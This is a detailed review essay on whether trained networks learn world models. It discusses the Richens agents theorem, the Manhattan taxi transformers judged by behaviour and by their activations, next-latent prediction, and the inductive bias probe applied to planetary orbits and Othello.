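In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents cannot avoid learning a world model. Whether this refutes Brooks depends on what "contain" means in their title. An outsider can compute the transition probabilities from the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action for every history and goal. This does not show that the agent stores those probabilities or consults them when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

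A lookup table satisfies the theorem too. An environment like the experimental one has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per goal, k can take 51 values, so an engineer who knows the environment could list the right first move for every either-or goal in about 102,000 entries. After the first move, the agent needs only a simple routine for returning to the right state and trying again. The outsider could extract accurate probabilities from this agent's choices, although the agent never estimates or compares a probability.

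Memory limits weaken this reply only for agents with much broader abilities than the theorem requires. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so no table could cover them all, whereas the 2,000 probabilities are enough to plan for any of them. An agent of limited size that succeeds at all such goals therefore very likely stores something equivalent to the probabilities. But the theorem's proof uses only a small set of goals, which a table can cover.

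Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together. But each goal produces a single choice, which shows only whether P is above or below some threshold, so the activations on any one occasion could encode nothing about the environment beyond the result of that comparison.

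Causal interventions could provide evidence that an agent consults a model. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, since an agent that responds sensibly when researchers alter its encoding of the world must already have a causal model. The worry seems overstated, because researchers observe the sensible response in such an experiment and do not have to assume it.

The objection limits the theorem to a claim about the function, but that claim is substantial. Leonard Savage and others had proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility. Those beliefs may be false, and it may even be possible to assign some to an agent that acts at random. The general agents theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities, and its premise rules out an agent that acts at random. But the premise already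 assumes something about the function, because it limits the failure rate on every goal in a set, whereas a test score is an average over the goals tested.

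## The Manhattan taxi model, judged by behaviour and by its internals

Two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether the same network contains a map of Manhattan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained the network on sequences of turns, tested its behaviour and concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's activations and found an accurate map, which the network uses to choose its turns.

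### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa and colleagues treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and token. Some tokens are invalid in some states. On a street map, the state is the intersection where the taxi is, the tokens are directions such as N or SW, and a direction is invalid if no street leaves the intersection that way.

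A network recovers the automaton if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q,

L_network(s) = L_world(q)

The left-hand side is the set of continuations, of any length, that the network can generate after s, and the right-hand side is the set that are valid from q. Vafa and colleagues prove that the condition holds if and only if, after every valid sequence, the network gives a positive probability to every valid next token and to no others. This follows because a continuation is valid exactly when each of its tokens is valid at its turn, so a network that is right about every next token is also right about every continuation. Real networks give every token some probability, so a token counts as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, usually 1%.

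Being right about almost every token is a much weaker condition. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. If the columns are 1,000 high, each can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. In those states, every move is legal. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 would therefore score nearly perfectly on a test of legal moves, although it has no information about the board.

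### Compression and distinction

A better test has to look more than one token ahead. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that, in an automaton with no duplicate states, any two different states have some continuation that is valid from one and invalid from the other, though that continuation may be long.

Take a board with two columns, each three high. The moves 1, 2 put one disc in each column, while the moves 1, 1 put two discs in column 1. Both columns are still open in both positions, so the legal next moves are the same. But two more discs in column 1 are legal after 1, 2 and illegal after 1, 1. Six continuations separate the positions in this way without containing a shorter opening that already does so: 11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121 and 2211. Vafa and colleagues call such a set the boundary between two states, and they use it to define three scores:

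- Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the network gets right, by accepting the continuation after one sequence and rejecting it after the other. The model that ignores the board gets none of the six.
- Distinction precision starts from the continuations by which the network itself separates the two sequences, and measures how many of them really separate the two states.
- Compression precision uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as 1, 2 and 2, 1. Every continuation is valid after both or after neither, so the pair fails if the network accepts any continuation after only one of them.

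The model that ignores the board would get a perfect compression score, because it treats all sequences alike. A good compression score is therefore informative only together with a good distinction score.

### Training on taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues built their dataset from New York taxi records for early 2014. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The records gave only the places where each ride began and ended, so the researchers had to construct the routes themselves. They did so in three ways:

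- the shortest path between the two places (2.9 million routes)
- the shortest path after random changes to the lengths of the streets, to imitate traffic (31 million routes)
- random walks through the street map, which have no connection with the recorded rides (91 million routes)

Each training sequence lists the start, the destination, the turns and an end token. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on each dataset and tested them on start-destination pairs that were not in the training data. Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

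| Training routes | Top next token is legal | Linear probe finds the current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and none of the networks was perfect. All three seem to have learned the map when judged by the older tests (the first two columns of figures), but the two models trained on shortest paths do badly on the new scores. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states it treats two routes to the same state differently.

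Some of these low scores are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a street that leads away from the destination. This counts as an error in the distinction scores, because the street exists. The testers also generated the opening turns by random walks, and such sequences were very rare in the training data of the models trained on shortest paths. Low scores for these two models show that they compute something other than the rules of the street map, but their training data did little to favour learning those rules.

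The compression test is also very strict. The testers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and the pair failed if a single token in any of them fell below the threshold. If each continuation has 50 moves, each pair has 1,500 chances to fail. A network that went wrong independently on one move in 2,000 would pass on only 47% of pairs.

The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11, presumably because the network then accepted many illegal moves. They conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent. This is correct if coherence requires perfect scores, but the random-walk model came much closer at 0.01% than its scores in the table.

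### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues asked each network for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then used an algorithm to look for a street map that fitted those routes, so that they could display the map the routes implied. The algorithm kept all the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. It added a false street, at most half a mile long, only when a route took a turn that did not exist.

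The map for the random-walk model contained many impossible streets. Some had a label such as "northwest" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers across several blocks. Even with these streets, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. The researchers also took correct routes and changed random turns, so that errors appeared in as many routes as in the network's output. The map built from these altered routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was not following a correct map and making occasional mistakes.

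They also tested the networks on detours. As a network gave directions, they sometimes replaced its turn with the legal turn to which it had given the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust. 93% of its routes were still valid when they replaced half of its turns, but only about 51% were when they replaced three quarters.

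Vafa and colleagues applied the same scores to Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while a version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. With random detours on 10% of moves, 97% of the random-game network's games were still valid, compared with 5% of the championship network's. So a network can score well on these metrics. In both domains the networks trained on random sequences did best, plausibly because expert games and shortest paths leave out most of the legal moves.

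The researchers also gave language models puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. MIT publicised the study under the headline *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world*. That claim is much broader than the experiments support, since most of them used small networks trained only on turns or Othello moves.

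### A map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, the best of the three. It has 48 layers, and each token has 1,600 activations at each layer. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections to get a position vector. To decode the taxi's position on a new ride, they compared the model's activations with these averages and picked the closest. At layer 18, this method was right on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the intersections.

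To test whether the network uses this information, Beckmann and colleagues also edited the encoded position. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. From the intersection one block west of the destination, the right move would be east. The researchers subtracted the position vector of the taxi's real intersection at layer 11 and added the vector of the other one. If the network uses the encoded position, it should then choose east. In 200 such scenes, it chose the move that fitted the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections and 0% without an edit. In a larger experiment, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

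A map also needs streets. The position vectors turned out to contain the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections, but this does not reveal where each street leads. Beckmann and colleagues tested that in two ways:

- They inserted an intersection's position vector into the network, fed it a move and checked which position vector grew most in the activations. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and was among the top five for 93.3%.
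- They trained a linear probe for each direction to predict, from the activations during an ordinary ride, which intersection a move that way would reach. On intersections left out of the probe's training, it picked the right one out of 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time.

The experiment with inserted vectors is stronger evidence than the probe, because the network itself produces the next position, whereas a probe may detect information that the network does not use. Together, the results suggest that the network encodes the street map's states and most of its transition function.

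The network seems to keep track of its position by updating it after each move. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from the activations of earlier tokens, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Erasing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect.

Besides choosing legal streets, the network has to steer the taxi towards its destination. For that, it uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern in the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination with a typical error of 18°. When they set the compass to another direction, the taxi travelled roughly that way. When they removed it, the taxi reached only 23% of distant destinations (those 18 to 32 moves away), down from 94%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal.

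### Overlapping position vectors

If the network has a good map, its illegal moves need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to overlap between the position vectors. The network must fit more than 4,500 of these vectors into 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among them lies in only 244. The vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so activity that represents one intersection also partly represents others.

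Suppose the vector for the taxi's true position has a strength of 10, and another intersection's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The other intersection then registers at 6.5, so noise has to shift the difference by more than 3.5 before the wrong intersection looks more likely. If the strength of the true position falls to 5, the difference falls to 1.75, and half as much noise is enough.

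Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next move will still be legal, and it can often use its earlier positions to correct the error. In later work on the inductive bias probe, described in the next section, Vafa and others treated a tendency to group states by their legal moves as a shortcoming. Beckmann and colleagues reply that a model can group states this way and still have an accurate map, and that the grouping can even protect the map from errors.

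The network represents the taxi's true position most weakly in situations it rarely encountered in training. Training routes typically began 9 moves from their destination, but the random pairs used for the reconstructed map were typically 32 moves apart. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated that test, the network reached its destination on 81% of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. Of the illegal moves, 57% came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 5.4% of those in the test but only 0.1% of those in training.

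To check the explanation, the researchers removed the noise from the encoded position just before illegal moves. This lowered the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. They could also cause illegal moves on rides that had been going well by weakening the encoding of the true position and adding noise.

The detour test also leaves the taxi far from its destination after many moves, because it repeatedly forces the turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and that turn almost always leads away from the destination. A single forced turn did not by itself disturb the encoded position any more than a turn the network generated.

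Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the network had encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the two routes the same and only moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. For this network, the score mainly reflects how hard the rest of the journey is, although it was meant to test whether the network recognises that two routes lead to the same place.

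### Supplying the true position

If the network has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position, supplying the correct position should improve its performance. Beckmann and colleagues worked out the taxi's true position from its moves and added the correct position vector to the activations after each move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their run of the detour test, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

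The experiment is good evidence that the later layers can use the position vectors correctly in unfamiliar situations. Correcting the positions eliminated illegal moves in about two thirds of the rides that had them, which random errors in the map itself would not explain. It helped much less with detours, where more than a quarter of rides still failed. The correction may have been too weak, or those rides may have other problems. The researchers also took the correct positions from the real map, and the network still gets lost without them.

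### The models trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues applied their methods to the other two networks from the 2024 study, with very different results.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection read by a probe | Exact set of legal moves | Typical error when steering by the compass | Rides with no illegal move | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
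| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 26° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18° | 91.5% | 63.1% |

"Decoded reliably" means decoded correctly on at least 90% of visits. The two models trained on shortest paths have a rough but usable code for which way to go, but they lack a good code for position. The two studies' findings on these networks largely agree.

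The figure of 12.7% somewhat exaggerates how little the shortest-path model encodes. A trained linear probe identified the taxi's position correctly 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% in the 2024 study, while averaging did so 53.9% of the time. But editing the position with the probe's directions changed the taxi's next move as intended only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averages. The network contains information about the position, but neither method identified a form of it that reliably controls the network's moves.

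This comparison also supports the behavioural metrics. All three networks got 100% on the test of legal next moves, while the distinction scores and the detours distinguished the one with the good internal map. A smaller network, which Beckmann and colleagues trained on random walks, shows why legal moves are weak evidence. After 1,500 of its 300,000 training steps, it encoded the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably decode its position at only 9%. It had apparently learned which kind of intersection it was at before it learned which one. This is a milder case of the problem with the Connect-4 model, which also makes legal moves without tracking the state.

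### Next-latent prediction

If ordinary training does not guarantee a reliable world model, a different training objective might help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary training puts little pressure on a transformer to summarise the past, because attention lets it look up any earlier token. They train a second, small network alongside the transformer to predict its next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. The transformer learns both to predict tokens and to produce activations that the small network can predict.

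Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the activations at each step must contain everything in the past that is relevant to the future. The current activations and the next token are then enough to determine the next activations, as in the recurrent networks in the previous section, so any information needed from the past must already be in the current activations. This makes them the kind of belief state discussed there, although the theorem again assumes perfect prediction.

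They trained networks on the random walks through Manhattan, for six passes through the data instead of one:

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression precision | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The new objective did best overall, but predicting several tokens ahead did equally well with detours. Teoh and colleagues chose their test routes differently from the 2024 study, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

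Beckmann and colleagues tested a next-token model and a next-latent model of the same size. The next-latent model encoded streets better, with a probe accuracy of 94.8% compared with 81.9% for the next-token model, and it lost track of its position less than half as often. Yet it was hardly better at driving. It made no illegal move on 97.3% of rides, compared with 96.7%, and succeeded on 78.5% of detours, compared with 77.5%. Both models drove better than the original random-walk model, which is much larger but had one sixth of the training. Longer training may therefore have improved behaviour more than the new objective did.

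### What each verdict means by "world model"

The two studies use "world model" in different senses. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the world model in terms of the function a network computes, which must accept all valid continuations of every valid sequence and no others. The random-walk model fails this test, and nothing that Beckmann and colleagues found changes that. Their repair experiment starts from the fact that the network makes illegal moves.

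Beckmann and colleagues mean that the network encodes the intersections and streets and uses them to choose its moves, which is a claim about the mechanism. The random-walk model probably meets the stricter definition of a world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. A simple method can read the position from the activations, and editing the position encoded there changes the moves. The position is also hard to read from the input, which contains only the start, the destination and the turns. A probe that Vafa and colleagues trained on an untrained network found the right intersection only 10% of the time.

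The disagreement is only about the step Vafa and colleagues take from the function to the mechanism. They describe the reconstructed map as a picture of the network's world model, and they use the control with random errors to rule out a network that has the right map but makes mistakes in following it. But that control covers only random mistakes. If the network represents the taxi at the wrong intersection, it will produce turns that suit that intersection, and these errors are not random. The reconstruction algorithm treats the taxi's position as always correctly tracked, so it can fit these turns only by adding streets that don't exist. A network with a correct map and faulty position tracking can therefore produce the tangled map that Vafa and colleagues published.

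A defender of the 2024 verdict could reply that an internal map is of little use if the network still fails on long journeys. One use that Vafa and colleagues have in mind is mapping an unknown city by training a network on its traffic, and someone who tried this could not rely on the network's routes. Beckmann and colleagues' methods would not help much either, because they needed the real map to match each set of activations to an intersection. Beckmann and colleagues prefer to ask separately how well a network encodes the streets, tracks its position and finds its way, rather than whether it "has" a world model.

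Beckmann and colleagues' evidence is also newer and less tested. It comes from a September 2026 preprint, whereas Vafa and colleagues presented their study in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the preprint. It covers a single domain with a finite number of states and no randomness, where researchers can check every encoded position against the truth. Nobody has a complete list of the states a language model should encode, so both the behavioural metrics and the search for position vectors would need major changes before researchers could apply them to one.

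## Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

The tests on the taxi networks evaluated each network as it stood after training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose fine-tuning a model on a little data from a new task and judging it by how it predicts the rest.

Their main example comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from a law of force:

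F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) quotes Vafa as saying that the two models worked "essentially the same way" for predicting orbits, though Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and tides. For a single planet and its sun, Kepler's geometry and Newton's force are therefore different ways to compute the same function, and no score on predicted positions can distinguish them. They should differ in what they make easy to learn, because someone who already calculates orbits from forces needs few examples to learn to report the forces.

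### Learning from little data

The proposal draws on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other. Suppose a task has eight possible inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a learner has seen five of them. Eight functions match those five answers and differ on the other three inputs. Whatever the learner predicts for an unseen input, the prediction is correct under four of the eight functions, so the learner averages 1.5 correct answers out of three. A learner can beat guessing only if some functions are more likely than others and its inductive bias favours the more likely ones.

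A world model also favours some functions over others. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states and a rule φ that assigns a state to each input. It allows only functions whose output depends only on the state. MIT illustrates this with a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The input is the list of calls, and the state is the pad where the frog ends up. If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it to the second. If a new task is to predict whether the frog is in the shade, a learner with this world model, given the answer for one of these lists, should give the same answer for the other.

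The inductive bias probe repeats this test many times. The researchers give each state a random yes-or-no label, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs and record its predictions for other inputs. They do this with 100 different sets of labels. If m(x) is the fine-tuned model's prediction for input x, the two scores are

same-state score = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

different-state score = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

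A model that always predicts "yes" has a same-state score of 1 and a different-state score of 0, so neither score means much without the other. An ideal learner has a same-state score of 1 but a different-state score of only 0.5, since two different pads get the same random label half the time. A learner that tosses a coin for every input also has a different-state score of 0.5, but it does badly on the same-state score because it often gives different answers for the same pad. Even an ideal learner doesn't score 1 on both, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

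The general version of the probe handles outputs that are numbers and states that can be more or less similar. It measures how well the model's prediction for one input reveals its prediction for another, across all the fine-tuning datasets D:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of E[loss(h(m(x)), m(x′))]

Here h is any function from a permitted set, and E is the average over datasets. For comparison, the researchers use the same datasets to train an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as input. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of I and average the model's value of I within each group. If the model generalises as the oracle does, a plot of these averages against the oracle's values follows a 45° line.

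### The force on a planet

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets that orbit a star and do not affect each other. They recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun, so each bin is about two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

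The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

The state used in the probe consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Each of the 100 new tasks was to predict a linear function of that state. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. Their results were far from the 45° line.

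Vafa and colleagues then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They ran the search on five samples of predictions:

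| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these equations resembles Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance. When the same search used the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

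The five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, made all the predictions. The evidence therefore does not support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The disagreement between the formulas shows that no short formula describes this function well, and that the search settled on a different bad approximation each time.

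The comparison with the oracle is also not entirely fair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so it can barely be inferred from the positions, but the oracle receives it as an input. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. This helps because only the distance changes along an orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. The search again found a wrong law, m₁/exp(r).

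A smaller test used three large language models from mid-2025, all since superseded: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without being told what those values represented, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test mainly measured whether they would recognise unlabelled numbers as forces.

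### Lily pads and Othello boards

The frog's row of pads is the simplest domain in the study. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the frog's next call. All five always ranked a legal call first, and with only two or three pads they also scored well on the probe. Their probe scores fell as the number of pads rose to five. The transformer did worst, with a same-state score of 0.48 and a different-state score of 0.68, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network.

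In Othello, the state is the board. At least 99% of each network's top-ranked moves were legal, but the probe showed little sign that training on games had given the networks a bias towards the board. The table compares networks that had learned to predict moves with copies that started from random weights. The last two columns give accuracy on a separate task with much more training data, predicting whether black or white has more discs.

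| Network | Same-state score, random start | Same-state score, pretrained | Different-state score, random start | Different-state score, pretrained | Accuracy on majority task, random start | Accuracy on majority task, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 76% | 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 79% | 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75% | 96% |
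| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 82% | 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82% | 97% |

Pretraining did not improve the transformer's same-state score on the probe, and it lowered the different-state score. Yet it reduced the transformer's errors from 25% to 4% on the majority task, which depends only on the board. The transformer must therefore have learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. The probe also covered few positions. The researchers used only the 210 move orders that lead to one particular ten-move position, so that networks could not score well merely by noticing that two games contain the same moves in a different order.

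Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe predicts how well a network will learn new tasks. They calculate a ratio for each network by dividing its same-state score by one minus its different-state score. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on three tasks about the board, but they give only the size of the correlations, not the sign. Their published figures for the ten networks give negative correlations of these sizes, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. The untrained RNN strongly influences this result, because its different-state score of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 4.6. The same-state score alone is positively correlated with accuracy, at between about 0.5 and 0.8. The probe may therefore have some predictive value, but not in the form Vafa and colleagues claim.

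A more convincing result is that the networks distinguish less well between states that allow the same next moves. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. The pretrained transformer had a different-state score of 0.46 for such pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five networks showed this gap, both in Othello and on the lily pads, where all the pads except the two at the ends allow the same calls. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right.

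Next-token training could easily produce such a bias, because only the legal moves matter for the next prediction. But a network can group states this way and still have an accurate map, as the random-walk taxi network did.

### Bins, noise and context length

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law because of three design choices. The first is the use of bins to represent positions. A transformer gives each bin its own vector of initially random values, so two neighbouring bins start out no more alike than two on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the data.

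Liu and colleagues examined the vectors in the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The best linear readout of a bin's coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, this is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. In their further experiments on sine waves, the order of the bins emerged more readily with more data and fewer bins. By their fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality.

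Liu and colleagues call the poor spatial map a "deal breaker" for learning the law, since the force depends on distance. That claim seems too strong. The network predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must distinguish nearby bins, and its later layers could use position information that no linear readout can recover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form.

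One remedy is to have the network read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. When the network generates an orbit, it bases each new position on its earlier predictions, so small errors soon send the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors in its input. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

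Better predictions alone did not produce a Newtonian network. To get one, Liu and colleagues had to change the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can see. They used a simplified task with one planet and a star of fixed mass. They trained linear probes for the gravitational force and its components, and for quantities that describe the planet's elliptical orbit, including the ellipse's two half-widths and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the star. The table gives the probes' approximate R².

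| Context length | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 | higher |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

At intermediate context lengths, the encoding shifted steadily from one description to the other. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the network that is less like Newton's law.

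The reason is probably similar to the one Shmueli gives for false models that predict better than true ones. If a planet moved in a straight line at constant speed, its next position would be 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, where xₜ is its current position and xₜ₋₁ the previous one. When each position has an independent error of typical size σ, this expression has an error of about 2.2σ. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average out the errors.

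### Force from successive positions

The high R² for force in the short-context network is less impressive than it looks. Liu, in *Physics 1*, gives the formula for straight-line motion as a minimal test for transformers. Gravity adds a term to it:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

Here a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass, and Δt is the time between positions. Rearranging gives

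a ≈ (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁) / Δt²

This formula is a linear combination of three positions. The short-context network receives two of them and has to output the third. For a circular orbit of radius 1 with the time step that Liu and colleagues used, Δt = 0.2, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.997, and the true value is 1. A linear probe can therefore obtain the force from any activations that hold the two inputs and an accurate prediction, even if the network got its prediction from a lookup table. The long-context network also predicts accurately, but it need not keep the last two positions in a linearly readable form. The formula divides by 0.04, which multiplies any error in the positions by 25.

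Both networks contain the information for both descriptions. Two successive positions determine a planet's velocity, and if the star's mass is known, position and velocity determine the whole ellipse. The probes show only which description each network encodes in an easily readable form. By contrast, a study of oscillating systems, summarised by the US physics and AI institute IAIFI, used causal as well as correlational tests. It found that the transformer's output causally depends on its encoding of the matrix exponential, a standard mathematical tool for such systems.

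The short context would also not have worked in the original experiment. Liu and colleagues fixed the star's mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass by a factor of ten in their simulations. A heavier star pulls harder, so the same two positions can lead to different third positions, and a network needs at least three positions to estimate the star's mass. The findings of Liu and colleagues are good evidence that design choices affect which mechanism a network learns, but they do not establish that a suitable design would have made the original network learn Newtonian mechanics.

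### The stored model and the learning procedure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the orbit experiment went wrong because fine-tuning changes the network whose knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the network's unchanged activations. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation above 0.90 with the true values, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. They found that the fine-tuned network had discarded features that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas from the symbolic regression, three of which contain only a mass.

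Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. The linear probe failed to recover the explosion's energy, but a fully fine-tuned network estimated it fairly well, because it had learned to do so during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning does not always destroy what a network has learned. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the two methods gave almost the same result, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.81.

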